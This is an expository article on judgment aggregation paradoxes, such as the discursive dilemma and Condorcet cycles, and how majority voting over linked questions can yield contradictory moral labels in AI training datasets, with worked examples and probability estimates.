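# Judgment aggregation paradoxes in majority-voted moral verdicts

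## How consistent raters can produce a contradictory majority verdict

Judgment aggregation is the study of how to combine group members' yes-or-no answers to several connected questions into one set of answers for the group. The field grew out of a puzzle about majority voting. When the questions are logically related, taking a majority vote on each can produce contradictory answers, even if every member answered consistently. Legal scholars and philosophers worked on the puzzle with courts and committees in mind. The same puzzle arises when developers of AI systems ask several people for moral judgments and keep the majority's answers as training data.

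### How moral labels are made

A developer who wants a model to judge moral cases needs examples with answers. One way to get them is to start with short cases, such as one in which somebody breaks a promise or hides a mistake from an employer. For each case, the developer writes one or more propositions, such as "breaking the promise was wrong", and asks several raters to answer yes or no to each. The raters can be people or models standing in for them, and each answer is called a verdict. The majority verdict on a proposition becomes its label. The developer then trains the model to predict the labels from the text of the cases.

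Chatbots are trained with a related process, reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes it, evaluators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each answer, to these choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The method assumes that everyone's choices reflect a single true scoring function plus noise. When evaluators really do disagree, fitting one reward model to all of them already aggregates their views, in a way that Conitzer and colleagues consider opaque or flawed. A majority vote among several raters at least makes the aggregation explicit.

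One reason to ask several raters is that input from many people may give more accurate answers, as research on voting about matters of fact, cited by Conitzer and colleagues, suggests. They add that a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. There is also reason to ask raters more than one question about a case. A model that has seen only "wrong" and "not wrong" has no labels for the reasons behind either verdict, so a developer who wants those reasons must ask about them too. The answers to these extra questions are logically connected to the verdict.

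### The promise case

Suppose a developer puts three propositions to three raters, all about one case in which somebody breaks a promise:

- A: the promise was binding.
- B: nothing excused breaking it.
- C: breaking it was wrong.

All three raters accept the principle that C is true if and only if A and B are both true. A principle that ties answers together like this is a linking rule. A and B are its premises, and C is its conclusion. The raters' verdicts are as follows.

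| | A: binding | B: no excuse | C: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Most raters judged that the promise was binding, most judged that nothing excused breaking it, and most judged that breaking it was not wrong. Together, these majority labels violate the linking rule, which nobody disputes.

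No rater made a mistake in logic. Rater 1 thinks both conditions hold and concludes that the act was wrong. Rater 2 agrees that the promise was binding but sees an excuse, perhaps a medical emergency, and so does not call the act wrong. Rater 3 sees no excuse but thinks the promise was never binding, perhaps because it was made under threat, and so also does not call the act wrong. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, and the linking rule permits four of them: yes-yes-yes, yes-no-no, no-yes-no and no-no-no. Every rater gave one of these four, but the majority row is not among them. A quality check that discards raters who contradict themselves would therefore discard nobody here and would not remove the contradiction.

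The table also supplies the field's basic vocabulary, which List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, sets out formally. The agenda is the set of propositions on which the group must judge, together with their negations, so here it has six members: A, not-A, B, not-B, C and not-C. A judgment set is everything that one rater accepts from the agenda. Rater 2's judgment set is {A, not-B, not-C}. It is complete, because it contains one member of each pair, and consistent, because all of its members can be true together under the linking rule. The profile is the list of all the raters' judgment sets, in this case the top three rows. Finally, the majority set contains each proposition that more than half of the raters accept. If there are n raters with judgment sets J₁, …, Jₙ, and X is the agenda, then

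majority set = { p in X : the number of raters i with p in Jᵢ is greater than n/2 }.

With three raters the threshold is two, and the majority set is {A, B, not-C}.

Two conventions in these definitions matter when designing a labelling form. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) treats a judgment as binary, with no degrees of confidence. Rejecting a proposition also differs slightly from accepting its negation, because a rater who leaves a question blank accepts neither A nor not-A and so has an incomplete judgment set. In the promise case, the majority verdict can be contradictory even if every rater answers every question with full confidence.

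### Why the majorities come apart

The contradiction arises because the majorities for A and B consist of different raters. Raters 1 and 2 accept A, and raters 1 and 3 accept B. Only rater 1 belongs to both majorities, so only rater 1 accepts C. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit (2001) describes the general pattern, in which a different majority supports each premise and the people who belong to every one of these majorities are a minority of the group.

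The same contradiction can arise with more than three raters. If 60 out of 100 raters accept A and 60 accept B, as few as 20 may accept both, and then 80 reject C. With more premises, there may be no rater who accepts all of them, even though a majority accepts each one. List and Pettit imagine three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so every condition wins by two votes to one, but the group unanimously rejects the sacrifice that the three conditions together require.

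In the promise case, the majority verdicts can be contradictory only if majorities accept A and B but reject C, the claim that the act was wrong. The reverse can't happen, because anyone who accepts C also accepts A and B, so a majority for C guarantees a majority for each premise. If the linking rule uses "or" instead of "and", a majority can accept the conclusion while majorities reject each premise. Pettit gives the example of a workplace vote on a clocking-in system, which the staff think justified if it would raise productivity or reassure everyone that colleagues are doing their share. One employee believes only that it would raise productivity, another believes only that it would reassure people, and a third believes neither. Two of the three therefore reject each ground, but two of the three also support the system. A moral principle on which an act is wrong if it harms or deceives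 someone has the same structure, so a majority could judge an act wrong even though majorities deny that it harms anyone and that it deceives anyone.

### From the courtroom to the general problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* lists two forerunners of modern work on this pattern: Poisson, in *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases* (1837), and the Italian legal theorist Vacca, who described a similar problem in 1921. Scholars recognised them as forerunners only after the modern field was under way.

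The modern discussion began with two American legal theorists, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who from 1986 studied courts with several judges. In their best-known example, a defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds both a valid contract and a breach, another finds a contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. If the court votes on each issue and applies the legal rule to the results, the defendant loses, but if it votes directly on liability, the defendant wins. Kornhauser named this conflict the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992.

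The contract case is an invented example. Mongin (2012) reports in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* that the real cases Kornhauser and Sager examined were too intricate to look strikingly paradoxical, and that they introduced the contract case fairly late in their joint work, in 1993. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) advised courts to face the conflict between the two methods openly and take a "metavote" on which should decide the case. In *The Many as One*, Kornhauser and Sager (2004) point out that the two methods give the same result in most cases.

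The philosopher Philip Pettit extended the problem beyond courts and renamed it the "discursive dilemma". He chose "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, even without legal doctrine. He preferred "dilemma" because he saw a choice between two flawed options rather than a strict paradox. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk holding irrational views, or it can keep its views rational and sometimes overrule the majority. List and Pettit then modeled the problem formally and proved that it extends well beyond majority voting. Their result was the first in a series of impossibility theorems.

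### A clash of procedures and a contradictory set

Mongin insists on distinguishing the doctrinal paradox from the discursive dilemma, though many writers treat them as the same, and the difference matters in practice for labelling. The doctrinal paradox occurs when voting on the premises and deriving the conclusion gives one answer, but voting on the conclusion alone gives the opposite. The discursive dilemma occurs when the propositions accepted by majority vote are jointly inconsistent. Both occur in the promise case. Voting on A and B gives the verdict "wrong", voting on C alone gives "not wrong", and voting on all three propositions yields the contradictory set {A, B, not-C}.

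A developer who collects verdicts only on C will never find a contradiction, because there are no verdicts on A and B to conflict with the label "not wrong". The label still depends on the decision not to ask about A and B. If the developer collects and publishes all three labels, the dataset will contain the contradiction.

The dilemma can also arise where there is no agreed division into premises and conclusion. List gives the example of a government that must judge three propositions: that it can afford a budget deficit, that if it can afford a deficit it should spend more on health care, and that it should spend more on health care. A third of the members accept all three. Another third accept only that a deficit is affordable, and the last third accept only the conditional. Majorities then accept that a deficit is affordable and accept the conditional, but reject the spending. These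 three judgments contradict each other in ordinary logic, without any outside doctrine linking the propositions.

When a linking rule comes from outside, its status is open to dispute. When List and Pettit recast the court example, they treated the legal doctrine as one more proposition for the judges to vote on. Every judge accepts it, so the majority answers to the four propositions contradict one another by logic alone. Mongin doubts that this is faithful to the law. A doctrine may be a command or a rule rather than a proposition that can be true or false, and it may be improper for a court to settle it by the same vote that settles the facts. A similar question arises in moral labelling, where a linking rule may express the raters' own beliefs or come from the developer's instructions. If many raters privately reject the rule, a set of majority verdicts that breaks it is much weaker evidence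 that aggregation has gone wrong, since some of those raters may have broken the rule in their own answers. The promise case avoids this problem because all three raters accept the rule and apply it.

### Condorcet's cycle

A much older result about elections has the same structure. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majority voting on pairs of options can go round in a circle. Suppose three raters each rank a lie, a theft and a broken promise from worst to least bad:

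- Rater 1: lie, theft, broken promise.
- Rater 2: broken promise, lie, theft.
- Rater 3: theft, broken promise, lie.

Two of the three raters think the lie is worse than the theft, two think the theft is worse than the broken promise, and two think the broken promise is worse than the lie, so the majority verdicts don't identify a worst act.

Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows how to write such a cycle as a table of yes-or-no answers. The raters answer whether the lie is worse than the theft, whether the theft is worse than the broken promise, and whether the lie is worse than the broken promise. Rater 1 answers yes, yes, yes; rater 2 answers yes, no, no; and rater 3 answers no, yes, no. These answers are the same as in the promise case, so the majority row is again yes, yes, no. The only difference is the linking rule, which is now transitivity: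 if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z. Transitivity forbids only two of the eight possible rows, while the rule in the promise case forbids four, but both forbid yes, yes, no.

Condorcet seems to have seen the problem as one of logical consistency, with preferences only one place where it can arise. Mongin points out that he described the majority's choices as an "inconsistent system" of propositions. This link between cyclic preferences and logical inconsistency matters for AI training because evaluators compare chatbot answers in pairs. Conitzer and colleagues construct a group of 23 voters whose majority preferences run in a circle and apply three established voting methods to their ballots. Each method produces a different ranking with a different winner.

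### Safe, helpful, and not to be given

The same paper applies the discursive dilemma to AI feedback. Conitzer and colleagues respond to the worry that if developers take input from a broader range of people, as they propose, the input may be inconsistent and the resulting system may behave erratically. They grant that simple aggregation can have this effect and illustrate it with three evaluators who judge one output of a model. There is broad agreement that the user should be given the output if and only if it is both safe and helpful. Evaluator 1 thinks it is safe but not helpful, evaluator 2 thinks it is helpful but not safe, and evaluator 3 thinks it is both. A majority finds the output safe and a majority finds it helpful, but a majority also thinks the user should not be given it.

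Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' views, already has methods for this problem. One is to allow only consistent sets of answers and pick the one closest to what the evaluators reported. They do not see the problem as a reason to consult fewer people.

Like the contract case, this example is constructed, not drawn from a real dataset, but its elements are ordinary. According to the paper, some training methods already optimise for several attributes of an output, such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. If a developer collects separate majority answers on such attributes and on whether to release the output, a policy connecting those answers serves as a linking rule.

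## Which sets of moral questions can produce a contradiction

The promise case goes wrong because of how its three questions are connected, so a developer can look for the danger before collecting any verdicts by checking for a minimally inconsistent set. This is a set of propositions that cannot all be true together, but can be once any one of them is removed. The contradictory set from the promise case, {A, B, not-C}, is minimally inconsistent because any two of its members are compatible.

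Majority voting can produce contradictory labels exactly when the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. List credits the result to 2007 work by Dietrich and List and by Nehring and Puppe. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) gives a short proof, both halves of which are useful for designing a labelling task.

### Why pairs are safe and larger sets are not

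Majority labels cannot be contradictory if every rater is consistent and every contradiction in the agenda comes down to a pair of incompatible propositions, p and q. A contradiction would require one majority to accept p and another to accept q. Each majority contains more than half of the raters, so at least one rater would belong to both and would therefore be inconsistent. With five raters, for example, any two majorities of three share at least one person.

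For any minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions and any odd number of raters, at least three, each rater can hold consistent views while a majority accepts every proposition in the set. This can happen because three majorities need not have any member in common.

- (n − 1)/2 raters accept everything in the set except p.
- Another (n − 1)/2 raters accept everything in it except q.
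- The last rater accepts p and q, and so has to reject at least one of the others.

Each of these raters is consistent, because removing any member of the set removes the contradiction. But p and q each receive (n + 1)/2 votes, a bare majority, and every other member receives at least n − 1. In the promise case with 101 raters, this method gives A and B 51 votes each and not-C 100.

A single extra question can make a safe agenda unsafe. If raters judge only whether an act was harmful and whether it was both harmful and intended, the only possible contradiction is denying the first and accepting the second. Majority voting is safe here because the contradiction involves only two judgments. If the developer also asks whether the act was intended, the agenda has the same structure as the promise case.

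### An agreed rule with several conditions

Rules with more conditions create larger minimally inconsistent sets. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a rule for a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model extracts four yes-or-no answers from each comment: whether there was harm, whether it was intentional, whether the poster showed empathy and whether the poster apologised. The poster is not at fault if there was no harm, and is at fault if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, nobody is at fault if the poster showed empathy or apologised, and everyone is at fault otherwise.

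Here is how three raters who all follow this rule could answer:

| | Harm | Intent | Empathy | Apology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | no | no | poster at fault |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | yes | no | nobody at fault |
| Rater 3 | no | no | no | no | poster not at fault |
| Majority | yes | no | no | no | by the rule: everyone at fault |

The majority answers to the four conditions imply "everyone at fault", a verdict that all three raters reject. The four majority answers and the denial of that verdict form the five-member minimally inconsistent set. Without the verdict, the agenda could not produce a contradiction, because the rule allows every combination of answers to the four conditions.

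Munir and colleagues avoid publishing a contradiction because they combine only the answers on the four conditions and then derive the verdict from the result. Their software searches for the answers that conflict least with the comments, giving more weight to better-argued ones. Since they add no constraints linking the conditions, this amounts to a separate weighted majority vote on each. With equal weights, it would return "everyone at fault" in the table above. They report that their method changed the forum's verdict in 372 of 600 posts. That figure doesn't measure how often majorities contradict themselves, because the forum takes its verdict from the highest-scoring comment, which may differ from the majority's, and because Munir and colleagues deliberately chose controversial posts.

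### A principle that raters dispute

When raters disagree about a linking rule, a developer may decide to ask about the rule as well. Suppose a salesman tells a customer something untrue:

| | He deceived her | Deceiving a customer is always wrong | He acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

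This is List's health-care example with a moral principle in place of the policy, so the contradiction can again arise without a shared doctrine. Of the eight possible rows, only yes, yes, no is logically inconsistent, and one inconsistent row is enough for majority voting to produce a contradiction. Asking about the principle reveals the disagreement, but it also adds the third member of a minimally inconsistent set.

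Asking raters which rule they accept, and recording their answers, still lets the developer tell an error from a different moral view. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) treats a disputed constraint as one more variable, whose value indicates which constraint holds. In the promise case, the value 1 could stand for "wrong if and only if binding and unexcused" and 2 for "wrong if and only if binding, whatever the excuse". A rater who answers that the promise was binding, that there was an excuse and that breaking it was wrong has made a mistake under the first rule but not the second.

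### Parity between cases

Moral arguments often appeal to the principle that similar cases deserve the same verdict. Suppose seven raters judge X, who kept extra change from a shop, and Y, who kept an extra payment from a bank.

| | X and Y are morally alike | X acted wrongly | Y acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 raters | yes | no | no |
| 1 rater | no | yes | no |
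| Votes for "yes" | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

Six of the seven raters think cases X and Y are alike. Three of them condemn both, and three clear both. The seventh sees a difference, condemning X and clearing Y. Majorities therefore condemn X, clear Y and judge the two alike. Majority verdicts can contradict each other in this way even when nearly all raters agree that the cases are alike, if opinion on the verdicts is evenly divided.

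The developer can instead decide in advance that two cases are alike, for instance because they differ only in a character's name. Then "X acted wrongly" and "Y did not act wrongly" form a pair that is incompatible on its own. If the same raters judge both cases consistently, both will get the same number of "wrong" votes.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes the ETHICS dataset, part of which involves a related question. Workers wrote explanations for treating a person differently from usual, and other workers judged whether each explanation was reasonable. Accepting an explanation amounts to denying that the situation is like the usual one. If a developer also asked whether each treatment was wrong, the agenda would have the same structure as the table above.

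### Comparisons of the form "worse than"

Condorcet's cycle also fits the test. "The lie is worse than the theft", "the theft is worse than the broken promise" and "the broken promise is worse than the lie" cannot all be true, but any two of them can. Comparisons can also clash with simple verdicts, because an act that is worse than a wrong act must itself be wrong:

| | The theft was worse than the lie | The lie was wrong | The theft was wrong |
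|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Developers do mix the two formats. Delphi, a model examined in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), was trained both to answer yes-or-no moral questions and to judge which of two actions is more acceptable. Its training data came from five earlier datasets, including Scruples, in which annotators picked the less ethical of two actions, and ETHICS, which labels single scenarios.

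Asking fewer questions can prevent cycles. For a part of ETHICS that ranks scenarios by pleasantness, Hendrycks and colleagues had seven workers re-rank each pair of neighbouring scenarios in a list. If raters compare only neighbouring scenarios, every pattern of answers fits some ranking, so the agenda cannot produce a contradiction. But the order of the first and last scenarios is then inferred, and a majority might have rejected it. In the Condorcet example, if raters compared only the lie with the theft and the theft with the broken promise, the majority verdicts would imply that the lie is worse than the broken promise, though two of the three raters think the opposite.

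### Rating scales

Replacing yes-or-no questions with ratings doesn't remove the problem. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, number of workers and total output. All three accept that the third figure is the product of the first two.

| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | Total output (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 thousand | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
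| Expert 2 | 87 thousand | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106 thousand | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103 thousand | 30 million | about 3,016 billion |

Each expert's total equals their productivity figure times their employment figure. But multiplying the median productivity by the median employment gives 2,756 billion, while the median total is 2,900 billion. Multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, while the average total is about 3,016 billion.

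A moral rating can depend on other ratings in a similar way. Suppose raters score harm, intent and blame from 0 to 4, and agree that blame equals the lower of the other two scores. One rater gives 4, 4, 4, another gives 4, 0, 0 and a third gives 0, 4, 0. The medians are 4, 4 and 0, which break the rule and give a numerical version of the promise case. The averages are about 2.7, 2.7 and 1.3, which also break the rule, but by less.

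Averages preserve rules that only add. If total badness is harm plus betrayal, average total badness is average harm plus average betrayal. Medians can break such rules. If three raters score harm and betrayal as (1, 4), (4, 1) and (1, 1), both medians are 1, but the median total is 5. However, Dietrich and List point out that an average is meaningful only if the distances between points on the scale are not arbitrary, whereas a median requires only that the points be ordered. On a moral scale, it is hard to know whether the step from "very bad" to "bad" equals the step from "good" to "very good".

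Many datasets of moral ratings contain no such equation. For *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators rated the acceptability of several actions connected with one image, including returning stolen goods and feeling guilty about a theft, on a five-point scale. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes a method that converts each of three annotations of a chatbot's response to +1 or −1, adds them and rescales the sum to between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes another, which merges several language models' scores for a dilemma into one. Combining ratings one item at a time can't produce a contradiction until a developer adds a rule that connects the items, such as a formula for overall acceptability.

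### How moral datasets assign raters to questions

The proof that pairs are safe assumes that the same raters answer both questions, but moral datasets often don't meet this assumption. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) contains 292,000 rules of thumb (such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am") covering 104,000 everyday situations. One worker wrote each rule, and usually a different worker annotated it. There are 365,000 sets of annotations, so most rules have only one. For 400 of the rules, 50 workers each gave annotations. According to *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), these rules include 100 from each of the dataset's four sources.

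Forbes and colleagues also told workers not to write both a rule and its inversion for the same situation, such as "it's irresponsible to avoid the chores you are assigned" and "it's responsible to do" them. This makes the collection more varied but leaves out closely linked statements that would have made consistency easy to check. When workers labelled an action as good or bad, they recorded the judgment expressed in the rule, even if they disagreed with it, so these labels are not the workers' own moral verdicts.

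Other datasets have several raters per item but still spread related items across people. For *The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), three annotators each wrote a rule about the same chatbot exchange. New annotators then assessed the rules out of context, with three annotators per rule. For most parts of ETHICS, five workers relabelled each example, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed.

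If the same five people answered a whole group of linked questions, a four-out-of-five threshold would rule out any minimally inconsistent set of up to four propositions. At most one rater would dissent from each label, so at least one rater would have accepted all the labels in any set of four. But Hendrycks and colleagues describe five workers for each example, not a fixed panel for related examples. The relationships they mark in the data are shared scenarios and sets of scenarios with small differences in wording, which help to locate possible links but don't state linking rules.

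When separate panels answer each question, even two questions can produce a contradiction. One panel might judge whether an act was wrong and another whether it was permissible. If the population is evenly split and each panel is an independent random sample with an odd number of members, both panels will answer yes a quarter of the time. No rater has been inconsistent, so checking individual raters can't reveal the source of the contradiction. Reddit data has the same limitation because commenters choose which posts to judge. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) describes a collection of 22,451 posts that keeps every commenter's judgment, whereas earlier datasets usually kept one label per post. This preserves the disagreement on each post, but the raters still differ between posts.

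*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data annotation published between 2020 and 2025. It argues that current practice treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise, which majority voting or statistical inference then removes. When moral questions are linked, however, it matters a great deal who answers which question, whereas it would hardly matter if raters were interchangeable.

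*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) uses a better design for checking consistency, in which the same three annotators answered several questions about all 100 dilemmas and a majority vote settled disagreements. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.92 on what would be best for the person described but only 0.32 to 0.36 on the final decision. Anyone with their individual answers could test whether each annotator's decisions fitted a proposed linking rule.

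### Finding the links before labelling

Since datasets seldom state their links, a developer has to look for them. A workable procedure has five steps.

1. Write every proposition as a full sentence about a particular case, and settle any ambiguous words. Talat and colleagues note that "should I do my homework?" may concern what a person wants, what would serve that person's goals, or what the rules require. Two sentences that use "should" in different senses may have no logical link at all.
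2. Group the propositions that concern the same case or act. Within each group, look for conditions of a verdict, general principles, claims that cases are alike, and comparisons.
3. List the rows of answers that a consistent person could give. The earliest work on such problems, as Slavkovik (2016) recounts in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, started from lists of permitted ones and zeros. It helps if two people do this separately. Where their lists differ, the link is itself in dispute, and the developer may need to ask the raters about it.
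4. Search for minimally inconsistent sets. In a group of five propositions, each can be accepted, denied or left out, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, few enough for a simple program to check.
5. Assign each group to one panel of raters and keep each person's answers together. If no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members, majority labels will be consistent as long as the raters are. Otherwise, the developer must remove a question or combine the answers in another way.

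The fourth step becomes hard for large agendas. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that deciding whether an agenda is safe belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than checking whether a set of formulas can all be true. Questions about one case usually form a small group, but comparisons and parity claims can join hundreds of cases into a single agenda. A developer can then look for dangerous sets with a satisfiability solver, a program that checks whether formulas can all be true together. Finding one proves that the agenda is unsafe, but a partial search that finds none doesn't prove that it is safe.

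### Whether moral judgments have logical ties

The test doesn't depend on moral truth, so it still applies if, as some philosophers hold, moral sentences express attitudes and are neither true nor false. List allows "accepting" a proposition to mean wanting it to be true instead of believing it, and the underlying logic can be a deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission. The theory requires only a form of negation and a notion of consistency that meets a few basic conditions, such as that no one can consistently accept both a proposition and its negation.

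A more serious objection is that answers to moral questions often don't strictly imply one another, because duties conflict and have exceptions, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If intentional harm is usually wrong but sometimes justified, then "there was harm", "it was intentional" and "the act was not wrong" can all be true. Majority labels with that pattern may look odd, but they are not contradictory. The problem therefore arises in fewer cases. The objection doesn't apply to the salesman case, where the principle contains the word "always" and the raters are free to reject it. Developers can also write the exceptions into the rule, as condition B does in the promise case with "nothing excused breaking it". The logical link is then strict, though raters may disagree more about whether B holds.

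Changing the logic can also prevent contradictions. *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017) extends the test to several alternatives to ordinary logic and identifies a weaker one in which majority voting is consistent on every agenda. Majorities can still accept A, accept B and reject "A and B", so such a logic cannot count this combination as a contradiction. The serious drawback is that a developer who adopted it could no longer combine the separate labels "the promise was binding" and "nothing excused breaking it" to infer that breaking the promise was wrong.

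## How often the contradiction can be expected

Majority voting can produce a contradiction when the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. How often this happens depends on how the raters' opinions are distributed. The promise case is small enough to work out in full.

### If all consistent answers are equally likely

In the promise case, the linking rule determines a rater's answer on C from their answers on A and B. Each rater therefore has four consistent judgment sets: accept both premises, accept only A, accept only B, or accept neither. Three raters can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 profiles. A contradiction requires one rater who accepts both premises, one who accepts only A and one who accepts only B. There are six ways to assign these roles to three raters, so 6 of the 64 profiles lead to a contradiction. If the raters answer independently and all four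 sets are equally likely, the chance of a contradiction is 9.4%.

For larger panels there is a shortcut. A majority for C guarantees a majority for both A and B, so

chance of a contradiction = chance that A and B both win − chance that C wins.

With an odd number of raters, A and B each win half the time, independently, so both win a quarter of the time. With three raters, both win in 16 of the 64 profiles, and C also wins in 10 of those, leaving the 6 contradictory profiles already counted. Each rater has only a one-in-four chance of accepting C, so C rarely wins in a large panel. The chance of a contradiction is 14.6% with five raters and 21.6% with eleven, and it approaches 25% as the panel grows.

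Social choice theorists call the assumption of equal likelihood an "impartial culture". List (2002), *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, used it as a starting point for studying the paradox. The published version, List (2005), *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, also covers an "impartial anonymous culture", in which every possible tally of judgment sets is equally likely. Three raters can produce 20 tallies, only one of which is contradictory, so the chance falls to 5%. For very large panels it approaches 12.5% because, by symmetry, a quarter of all possible mixes of opinion contain majorities for both premises, and in half of those no majority accepts both premises together.

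Neither assumption describes real raters, who don't choose their moral views at random. The gap between 12.5% and 25% shows how much the expected frequency depends on the assumptions about raters' opinions.

### When opinion leans one way

Suppose that 40% of a population accept both premises, 20% accept only A, 20% accept only B and 20% accept neither. Then 60% accept A, 60% accept B and only 40% accept C. If a developer draws three raters at random, the chance of a contradiction is 6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 9.6%, almost the same as before. But the chance rises to 17% with five raters, 34% with eleven and 94% with 101.

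The population itself has contradictory majorities, and a larger panel resembles the population more closely. List proves the general result for independent raters drawn from the same population. The chance of a contradiction approaches certainty as raters are added if

- more than half of the population accept A,
- more than half accept B, and
- fewer than half accept both.

If any of these inequalities is reversed, the chance approaches zero. The table gives the chance for several populations. The third row is the example above, and the others come from List's calculations.

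| Both / only A / only B / neither (%) | 3 raters | 11 raters | 101 raters | 1,001 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 9% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 11% | 32% | 71% | over 99% |
| 40 / 20 / 20 / 20 | 10% | 34% | 94% | over 99% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 12% | 36% | 58% | 74% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 | 12% | 34% | 42% | 26% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5 | 13% | 30% | 16% | under 1% |

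Developers often hire more raters to average out individual quirks. This makes each vote share more accurate, but in the second, third and fourth rows the accurate vote shares are contradictory. More raters help in the last two rows, where a majority of the population accepts both premises. Even there, the chance of a contradiction rises before it falls, because a panel of eleven often misses a narrow majority for C while still finding the larger majorities for A and B.

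Small panels don't solve the problem either. With three raters drawn in this way, the chance of a contradiction is at most 2/9, or 22%, which it reaches when the three judgment sets needed for a contradiction are equally common and nobody rejects both premises. But the contradiction is less frequent in small panels because their labels depend more on who happens to be on the panel, so they often reach consistent labels by luck. In the 40/20/20/20 population, 35% of three-rater panels would label the act wrong, although 60% of the population think it was not wrong.

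The contradiction cannot arise in clear-cut cases, because anyone who rejects C must reject at least one premise. The share rejecting C therefore cannot exceed the share rejecting A plus the share rejecting B. If 20% reject A and 25% reject B, at least 55% accept C. Contradictions can arise only where the shares rejecting the two premises add up to at least half, so a dataset of obvious wrongs would contain few of them.

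These calculations assume that every rater is consistent. List does not claim that real people are, and points out that the assumption makes contradictory majorities less likely.

### How one rater's answers are related

Vote shares on the premises don't determine whether the contradiction occurs, because the same shares are possible with different overlaps between the people who accept each premise. If 60% accept A and 60% accept B, the share accepting both can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If the two answers are unrelated, it is 36%, so a large panel would accept A and B but reject the conclusion C.

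The risk falls if the same people tend to accept both premises. List notes that strong dependence between a person's answers drastically reduces the risk, and that perfect dependence removes it. In this example, the share accepting both passes 50% only when the correlation between the two answers exceeds about 0.58, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A general tendency to be strict or lenient might produce some correlation, but a rater can easily be strict about whether a promise was binding and lenient about whether an emergency excused breaking it, or the reverse.

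### More premises and other linking rules

Adding premises can make a contradiction less likely when opinion is evenly divided, because a contradiction requires a majority for every premise. With three premises and equally likely judgment sets, the chance is 8.2% for three raters and approaches 12.5% for large panels, which is half the large-panel figure for two premises.

Where each premise does have majority support, however, further premises make a contradiction more likely, because fewer people accept all of them. Suppose 80% of raters accept each premise and their answers are unrelated. With two premises, 64% accept both, so a large panel accepts the conclusion. With four, only 41% accept them all, and the panel rejects a conclusion whose every condition it accepts by four to one. For unrelated answers and k equally popular premises, a large panel avoids the contradiction only if the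 support for each premise exceeds the kth root of 0.5:

| Premises | Support needed for each |
|---|---|
| 2 | 71% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 93% |

List derives these thresholds for raters who each have some chance of judging true premises correctly, but the same arithmetic applies to any rate of acceptance. A detailed moral rule, with separate conditions for harm, intent, knowledge and lack of excuse, is therefore more likely to produce the contradiction than a simple one if most raters agree on each condition but the dissenters differ from one condition to the next.

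The same figures apply, with acceptance and rejection swapped, to a rule that joins its premises with "or", such as the rule that an act is wrong if it harms or deceives someone.

Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, extend the analysis to any number of premises and any rule that derives one conclusion from them. They let each rater have different probabilities of giving the possible answers, taken from a permitted range, and look for the assignment that makes a contradiction most likely. In every case they allow, as the panel grows, this worst-case probability is exactly zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of raters, or stays above some fixed level. The square-root decline occurs only when the conclusion repeats or negates a single premise.

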